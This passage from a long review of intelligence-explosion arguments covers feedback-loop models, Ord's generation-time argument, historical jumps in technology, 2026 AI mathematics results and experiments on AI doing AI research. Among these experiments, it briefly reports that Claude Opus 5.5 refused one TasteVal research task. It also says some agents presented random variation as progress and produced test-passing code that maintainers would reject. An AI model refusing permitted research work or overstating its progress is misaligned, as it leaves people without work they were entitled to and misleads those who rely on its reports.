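With σ at 0.5, research effort can never more than double, even if thinking becomes infinite. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, no value of λ is enough. Growth can then explode only if discoveries get easier as software improves, and in that case human researchers would set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

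There are sensible arguments for both kinds of relationship. Better researchers choose experiments more carefully and learn from small ones, so they need fewer chips. But researchers eventually have to test whether an idea works at full scale, which is expensive no matter who had the idea.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies respond by using much more computing per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. On this basis, they estimated σ at 2.58.

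They then made one change, replacing a company's raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The largest models had grown so much that each such experiment needed far more chips in 2024 than in 2014. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

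So the same 27 data points support both an explosion and a complete bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, but one of their observations counts against the first. If raw computing power were the right measure, allowing for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. The first version is also less stable than the second. When they calculated the price of computing differently, its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

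The data for the second version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year puts experiments at 90 percent of research computing and final training runs at 10 percent, which makes the ratio nine rather than a third. A constant error would not matter, but if the ratio changed over the years, the −0.10 could be badly wrong.

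Both estimates come from situations very different from the one the argument is about. Between 2014 and 2024, these companies never had a thousand times as many researchers as their chips could keep busy. A company might easily replace some experiments with thinking, but run out of ways to do so after a hundredfold increase in thinking.

### A threshold of 15 percent per point

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces more efficient algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in the one before it. The product of the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and if it is above 1, progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration.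 This method does not require knowing the exact form of the production function.

They have rough figures for two of the links. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, and they assume research effort has too, which makes r about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points. With r at 1, those points must at least double research effort for the next doubling to come sooner, so each point must make research about 15 percent more productive.

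Nobody has measured this last link properly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold, which works out to a 9 percent speed-up per point, well short of the threshold. The true figure is probably lower still, since people tend to overestimate their speed-up and staff time is only one part of research. But it is very likely rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

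The conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates that put total algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold or even tenfold a year. If it is tenfold and research effort still only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent a point, below the 9 percent average gain. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would imply a lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9 percent is also an average, and the rate may have varied. If all of the fourfold gain came with the last nine of the 16 points, it would be about 15 percent a point over those nine.

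Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary burst of growth. Suppose training depends on two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Those improvements can at most halve the total cost. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. The robots may clear the lower branches quickly, but the harvest then returns to its old pace.

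Computing power could limit the use of new algorithms as well as their discovery. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas help only at a larger scale, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could find excellent algorithms they can't use. But in a fuller version of the model, the supply isn't fixed, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data. This second loop can keep progress accelerating when the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

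Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. AI could therefore get better at raising AI's test scores at an accelerating rate, while its usefulness elsewhere rises slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It would meet the definition of recursive self-improvement but would not support the growth claim, unless one of the discoveries was something like a method for learning new skills from very little data.

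Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who presented the paper in a July note for METR (2026), call the calibration a very loose first draft. They list bottlenecks in data, training, experiments and running AI, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

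### Ord's case that self-improvement levels off

Toby Ord, now at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that an intelligence explosion is credible but that self-improvement is more likely to level off. AI companies have a gradual process in which thousands of people work with AI that does the coding and the simpler experiments, rather than the single program people used to imagine, which would rewrite its own code and become superintelligent before anyone could react. Ord doubts that coding is what holds research back. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, notice which conceptual problems matter, and occasionally come up with an idea as fruitful as neural networks were. He hadn't seen AI do this. Even if AI learned to do all of it, progress might still flatten as research became more complex or approached fundamental limits.

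Ord's dates are later than most for similar reasons. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range from about three years away to more than a hundred. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Much of the recent progress is also in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. The same method would be hard to use for learning to run a café, because the AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

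Ord's paper, published that August, points out that the growth model treats improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. In reality, AIs have to find an improvement and a company has to train a new model before the next round can start. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. An infinite gain by a definite date requires infinitely many rounds before that date, so the rounds have to shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two years, but the total for rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. Ord proves that if the rounds don't shrink fast enough, no amount of improvement per round can make up for it. Training runs can't become arbitrarily short, so at some point the rounds will stop shrinking fast enough.

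This rules out a mathematical singularity, which hardly anyone expects, but is compatible with the growth claim. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level of ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and, after one year, 1,806, even though the rounds never get shorter. Ord himself treats growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity as a main scenario.

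A minimum generation time also slows the earlier examples only modestly. With r at 2 and a first doubling of one year, the ten doublings take about 40 months, and the last takes only 16 days. If each doubling required a training run and so took at least three months, the total would rise to 49 months. The limit matters much more when the first doubling takes only a month, because it then applies from the start, and ten doublings take two and a half years instead of a few months. That delay could be shorter, since the calculation assumes one doubling per run and a single new model can include several improvements at once.

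Ord's doubts about AI's research skill are therefore a better reason to expect progress to level off than his theorem is. Those who disagree reply that AI might not need brilliant ideas if it can try a great many ordinary ones. Ord grants that this depends on how much of AI's progress has come from steady, incremental search, which AI may be able to do, and how much from rare new concepts. Unlike equations, experiments that set AI to work on real research problems can test this.

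The level at which progress flattens matters as much as whether it flattens at all. Ord notes that even a short period of seemingly explosive growth can cover a very large range of ability before the curve flattens. Early growth in a model with a ceiling often looks almost the same as in a model without one.

Ord also notes that A stands for efficiency in most of the models, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also spend their time making their successors more intelligent. But he warns that some measures can go to infinity without much happening. An AI that never failed at the kinds of tasks METR uses would have an infinite time horizon. It would be perfectly reliable at routine computer work but might still be less creative than a person and slower to learn anything new.

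## Past jumps in technology and in AI

No intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody can check these models against one. But other technologies have sometimes improved very abruptly, and their history gives some idea of how often and under what conditions this happens. AI's own history includes several months in 2026 when it solved famous mathematical problems far faster than people ever had.

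### AI Impacts' search for discontinuities

From 2015 to 2020, researchers at AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, events that put a technology well ahead of its previous trend. They collected around ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019) and eventually studied 38 trends. They measured a jump by extending the old trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and counting how many years it would have taken to reach the new level (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

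Explosives are the most extreme example. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old pace of two doublings per thousand years, that step would have taken roughly 5,600 years.

The researchers found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend:

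| Event | What improved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 13 m | 62.5 m |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic | More than a week | Hours |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | Largest earlier ship | About five times the weight |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic | Hours | Minutes |
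| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude a man-made object had reached | About 1 mile | 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Fastest liner | About four times as fast |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 564 m | 1,067 m |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power compared with TNT | 2 times | 4,500 times |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York | 14 hours | 24 minutes |
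| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | About 30 K | Over 90 K |

About a third of the trends contained at least one jump this large. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain one. AI Impacts (2015) treats it as a loose upper bound. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large jump in any year. If AI were an ordinary technology, the chance of a large jump between 2030 and 2050 would be about 2 percent.

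Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as the record-holding liner of 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919. By then they were much faster, so sixteen years of steady improvement showed up in the Atlantic record all at once. Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, but they relied on newly discovered physics and a huge increase in spending as well.

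Jumps were most common in features that weren't the main point of a product. Trends in these features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while all other trends averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was enormous, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. This pattern makes a jump in AI's general usefulness less likely, because that is what many companies are competing to improve.

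Fifteen of the trends sharply changed speed, and in 14 of them a change in speed coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose to about 125 K within about a year. A jump can therefore be a sign of more fast progress, but not always. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

The two AI trends in the study had no large jumps. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts considered several arguments that AGI will be an exception and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

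### From apes to humans

People who expect AGI to be an exception often point to human evolution. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, about 99 percent of the way through the history of nervous systems. The human brain then roughly tripled in size, and the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees became enormous.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution can't have added many genes in so short a time, so a small design change must be able to produce a huge gain in general ability. Natural selection favoured people who could chip hand axes and outwit one another, but the same brains could also do nuclear physics.

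Christiano replies that evolution did not select animals for usefulness. Chimpanzees are bad at technology because nothing selected them for it, so a modest change in what evolution favoured could have a large effect. AI companies select for usefulness at every step, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that this is a reason AI might develop differently from brains, but doesn't establish that it will. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also questions Christiano's reply, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

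A different explanation is that humans gained a new way to pass on knowledge. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that animals in most species pass on only their genes, so whatever they learn dies with them. Humans also pass on what they have learned, so knowledge accumulates. This explanation fits the timing better than a sudden gain in brainpower. People with roughly modern brains lived for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, and almost all technology came after farming began.

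If culture caused most of the jump, AI can't repeat all of it, because language models already learn from the text people have accumulated. AI might still make a smaller jump if a company found a way for copies of a model to learn permanently from one another's work.

### Hanson's growth modes

In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson modeled two million years of world economic growth as a sequence of modes, each with its own doubling time. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it another 140 times faster. If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days.

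That figure depends on an industrial doubling time much shorter than the real one. World output now takes about 23 years to double, and applying the same multipliers to 23 years gives a doubling time of one to two months. This would still be far faster than any growth rate in Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff.

Two transitions are very little evidence for a pattern. Estimates of output before modern times are mostly guesses based on population, and the fit doesn't identify AI as the cause of the next mode or show when it will begin. A smooth curve of accelerating growth can also fit much of the same history. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point with British output, where the Industrial Revolution is hard to see as a separate event. Hanson's data do show that the economy can grow much faster than people are used to. A farmer in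 1500 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would have badly underestimated growth over the next five hundred.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

The reasoning behind Christiano's test of takeoff speed applies to most things people want to build. A slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as valuable, so somebody will usually build it first.

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions of a technology come first but denied that they have a proportionate effect. An hour before physicists in Chicago first achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost big enough but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, even if it could. He thought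 economic growth would stay near its usual rate until a superintelligence abruptly ended it.

The transatlantic flight supports part of each argument. Weaker aeroplanes existed for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, as Yudkowsky would expect. But anyone who had followed their speed and range separately could have predicted the jump. Grace says the jump from intercontinental missiles was also predictable, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and any rocket that could cross an ocean had to be extremely fast. This is a reason to measure AI's separate abilities rather than wait for a change in economic output.

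Events since 2021 also support both sides. Weaker AI came first and already earns a lot of money, but world output has kept growing at about its old rate. The two sides disagree mainly about the final period before superintelligence, which nobody has observed.

Effective compute would grow a thousandfold in about three years even on its present trend, so the growth claim doesn't depend on Yudkowsky being right. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which you still wouldn't want to ski down.

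### Chess and Go

Games give the best record of how long AI takes to cross the human range. Chess programs took about 30 years to go from the level of a weak club player to beating the world champion. Mac Hack played its first tournaments at the weak club level in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997.

Go took about as long overall, but much of the progress came at the end. Programs reached beginner level in the late 1980s. In 1998 a strong amateur could give one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and win. By 2013 a program could beat a professional with a head start of four stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion without a head start in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in March 2016.

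Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a jump, because it added few new ideas to existing AI and still broke the trend in Go. But few companies had spent much on Go before DeepMind did, so much of the jump may have come from the sudden increase in money and talent. Such an increase is less likely in a field where companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's next major game-playing program, went from below beginner level to above the best humans within hours. It was given only the rules and began by playing random moves against itself. David Silver and his colleagues reported in 2018 that it took four hours to overtake Stockfish, a leading chess program, and 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games it learned from.

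AlphaZero's four hours of chess training are the most vivid evidence that nothing slows a machine's progress at human level. But they show how fast one program learned, not how fast the best programs were improving. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost six games and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year since 2013, so AlphaZero put computer chess roughly one year ahead.

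Self-play also needs a game that a computer can simulate millions of times, with exact rules and a clear winner. Mathematics shares some of these advantages because a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, although the problems were puzzles with known answers. A year later, as Fortune (2026) reported, an Anthropic model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, by finding a counterexample.

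On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Of the 372, it fully solved 63 percent and solved special cases of another 27 percent. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

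One paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed by saying that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line in the middle of a strip. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edges, and OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip's width. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the whole hypothesis. As Christiano would expect, a weaker version came first, but only by six weeks.

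djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen within six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. An older baseline gives a similar picture. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that half of all notable conjectures remain open after about 100 years. At that rate, resolving 32 percent would take 56 years.

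By Grace's measure, AI thus put mathematics between 34 and 56 years ahead of its trend, which is a large jump, though smaller than the ten in the table. The jump seems to have happened because models crossed a threshold. They had been getting better at mathematics for years, but this hardly affected the count of famous problems solved until the models were good enough for research, and then many problems were solved at around the same time.

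Counterexamples don't explain the jump, since they made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Mathematicians disagree more about how original the results are. Leech and colleagues suggest that the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis contained few new ideas, because it mainly combined two existing methods. But Roman Sauer, also writing for Proofs and Prompts, found one of his own techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

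Solving problems is also only part of mathematics. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs are a by-product and that the real product is human understanding. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but had no doubt that some uses would follow once people understood the ideas.

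### Discoveries in other fields

A jump in AI's general ability should speed up discovery in many fields at once. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looked for such a speedup in public records up to August. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a probable one in mathematics, and no clear one in the efficiency of algorithms.

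Developers of the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft's count rose to about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. The number of more serious flaws generally increased less than the number of minor ones, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers actually exploit grew much more slowly. Some of the increase may also reflect how much companies now spend on looking for vulnerabilities.

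The mathematical evidence was still weak in August. AI had helped to resolve only three problems on the well-known lists that METR checked. Progress on the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős is hard to measure because nobody reliably recorded when each was solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. The number of papers is also a poor guide. Submissions in combinatorics doubled between January and July 2026, but Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers on the preprint server arXiv didn't seem to contain more results than before 2022.

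The most surprising result in METR's study is that the algorithms it followed, including Stockfish, kept improving at their usual rates, even though a computer can measure every improvement. Easily checked results are therefore not enough for AI to speed up a field. METR suggests that AI may be worse at these problems, people may have spent less on them, or AI companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. Secrecy would matter most for the growth claim, because recursive self-improvement needs better algorithms.

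One of METR's series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since jumped. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Between 2010 and 2024, people lowered the best known value by 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A reduction that large would have taken about 700 years at the pace since 2010, or about 15 years at the average pace since 1969. This trend therefore ended after its jump, as the growth in pyramid height did.

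### ARC-AGI-3

The best candidate for a jump in general ability comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that was meant to measure such ability. It was made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and consists of small computer games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and a top score requires finishing as efficiently as people do. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

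Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup by November. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat what they have seen. Learning an unfamiliar game is also much closer to general intelligence than proving a theorem is.

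But a percentage can exaggerate a change in ability. If most of the games are about equally hard, a model that improves steadily will fail nearly all of them and soon afterwards pass nearly all of them. Astra also gained 30 points from a different setup, which shows how much the score depends on things other than the model. The games, though unfamiliar, are short and have a definite end, so developers can build similar ones and train models on them.

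Broader measures moved much less. Fable 5.2's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index represented about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and neither Fable 5.2 nor Astra met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The jumps of 2026 were therefore mostly in tasks with checkable results, while general ability rose more steadily.

However, that rise has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason before they answer. Grace found the same pattern in many older technologies, where a new method mattered less for the first jump than for the faster growth that followed.

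## Experiments on AI doing AI research

Mathematical models of self-improving AI assume that AI can do AI research and speed it up. Researchers have tested this mainly on coding and small experiments, because both produce results within hours or days.

### Programmers with and without AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

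Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent. The programmers knew fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was mainly about AI's effect. This is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of AI's benefits that relies on users' reports, including surveys of AI companies' staff.

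Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew many things about them that nobody had written down. AI may well have helped more with new or unfamiliar code. The trial also tested software maintenance rather than AI research, and the AI models it used are now far out of date.

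METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), which made them about 1.2 times as fast. The newcomers took 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI could have had no effect on either group.

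AI tools had improved between the trials, but so many programmers now relied on them that the comparison had become unreliable. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

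METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the data suggest, because the missing tasks are those where AI saves the most time, but the data don't show how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts METR's overall estimate at a 6 percent speedup, rising to 20 percent under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. The trial doesn't rule out a much larger speedup in 2026, but evidence for one has to come from elsewhere. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials in which each person works either always or never with AI.

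### RE-Bench and longer projects

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, tests AI agents working alone on seven machine-learning engineering problems and compares them with human experts. The experts had eight hours to get the highest score they could. They were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

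*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the agents of 2024 and 2025 beat human experts when both had little time but lost when both had a lot. The agents found the easy improvements quickly and then got stuck, while people kept making progress. The apple-picking model describes this pattern, which suggested that AI was still far from replacing researchers on long projects.

RE-Bench is now almost too easy to be useful. METR counts an attempt as a success if it matches the average score of people who spent about eight hours on the problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives success rates of 9 percent for the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38 percent for GPT-5, 62 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released at about the same time as Opus 4.6, scored only 25 percent. The benchmark has only seven problems, so a weakness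 on a few of them can lower a model's rate a great deal. Most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomous work had also reached their ceiling by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

High scores can also overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

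AI that matches an expert over a working day may still fall behind over weeks. In July, METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, people had cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, so the easy improvements were mostly gone. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then had AI agents start from the March record and calculated how much could be spent on them before people would have achieved more for the same money.

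That budget was between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only random variation that looked like progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but people were still the better investment for larger budgets. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain. Experiments used 70 to 90 percent of the money in most runs, probably because the agents ran many unnecessary ones, so an AI that chose its experiments better could make much more progress on the same budget.

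### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI chooses experiments, separately from how well it codes. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

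The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field, then worked with the same Coder and budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

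The main result is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Their final scores usually differ, so the comparison uses the lower one. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert had after 40, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model's score after 40 hours is one the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and took the geometric mean of the results. To compare models far from the experts' level, they used GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as intermediate points of comparison.

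| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 thus needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. It refused one of the eight tasks, so this estimate rests on only seven, and its interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and has doubled every three months since (interval 1.7 to 5 months). The faster trend covers only about three doublings, from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5.

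Final scores rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no clear acceleration. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold but the final score rose only 13 percent. The multiplier can rise much faster than the score because progress usually slows towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach the same score many hours sooner. The multiplier is the better guide to how far AI can stretch a limited supply of chips, but it is less informative about whether AI can find things that people would miss.

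TasteVal provides little evidence about whether AI can produce original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the published literature. Most followed known recipes or combined known methods, and some changed a method. None contained a newly invented part, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to produce a new idea, or the tasks may not need one.

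Unlike most research, the tasks also give the Researcher a clear score for checking its progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed this score from four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts didn't try the version without a score. The models also accounted for random variation less well than the best experts, who first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

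In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether thinking can replace computing power, a central question in the dispute over an intelligence explosion on existing chips. They made Opus 5.0 do much more thinking between experiments, and it used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53 percent higher total cost. The interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain, so this is only a hint that thinking and computing power are partly interchangeable.

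Jaffe and Sherburn also put their growth rate into two existing models. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's settings from August, the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress in algorithms would sustain its own acceleration under most of the values they consider plausible, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. Both assume that skill at experiments on one chip grows as fast as skill at AI companies' far larger experiments.

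### Do small discoveries work at large scale?

How many chips automated researchers need depends partly on whether ideas found with small models also work in large ones.

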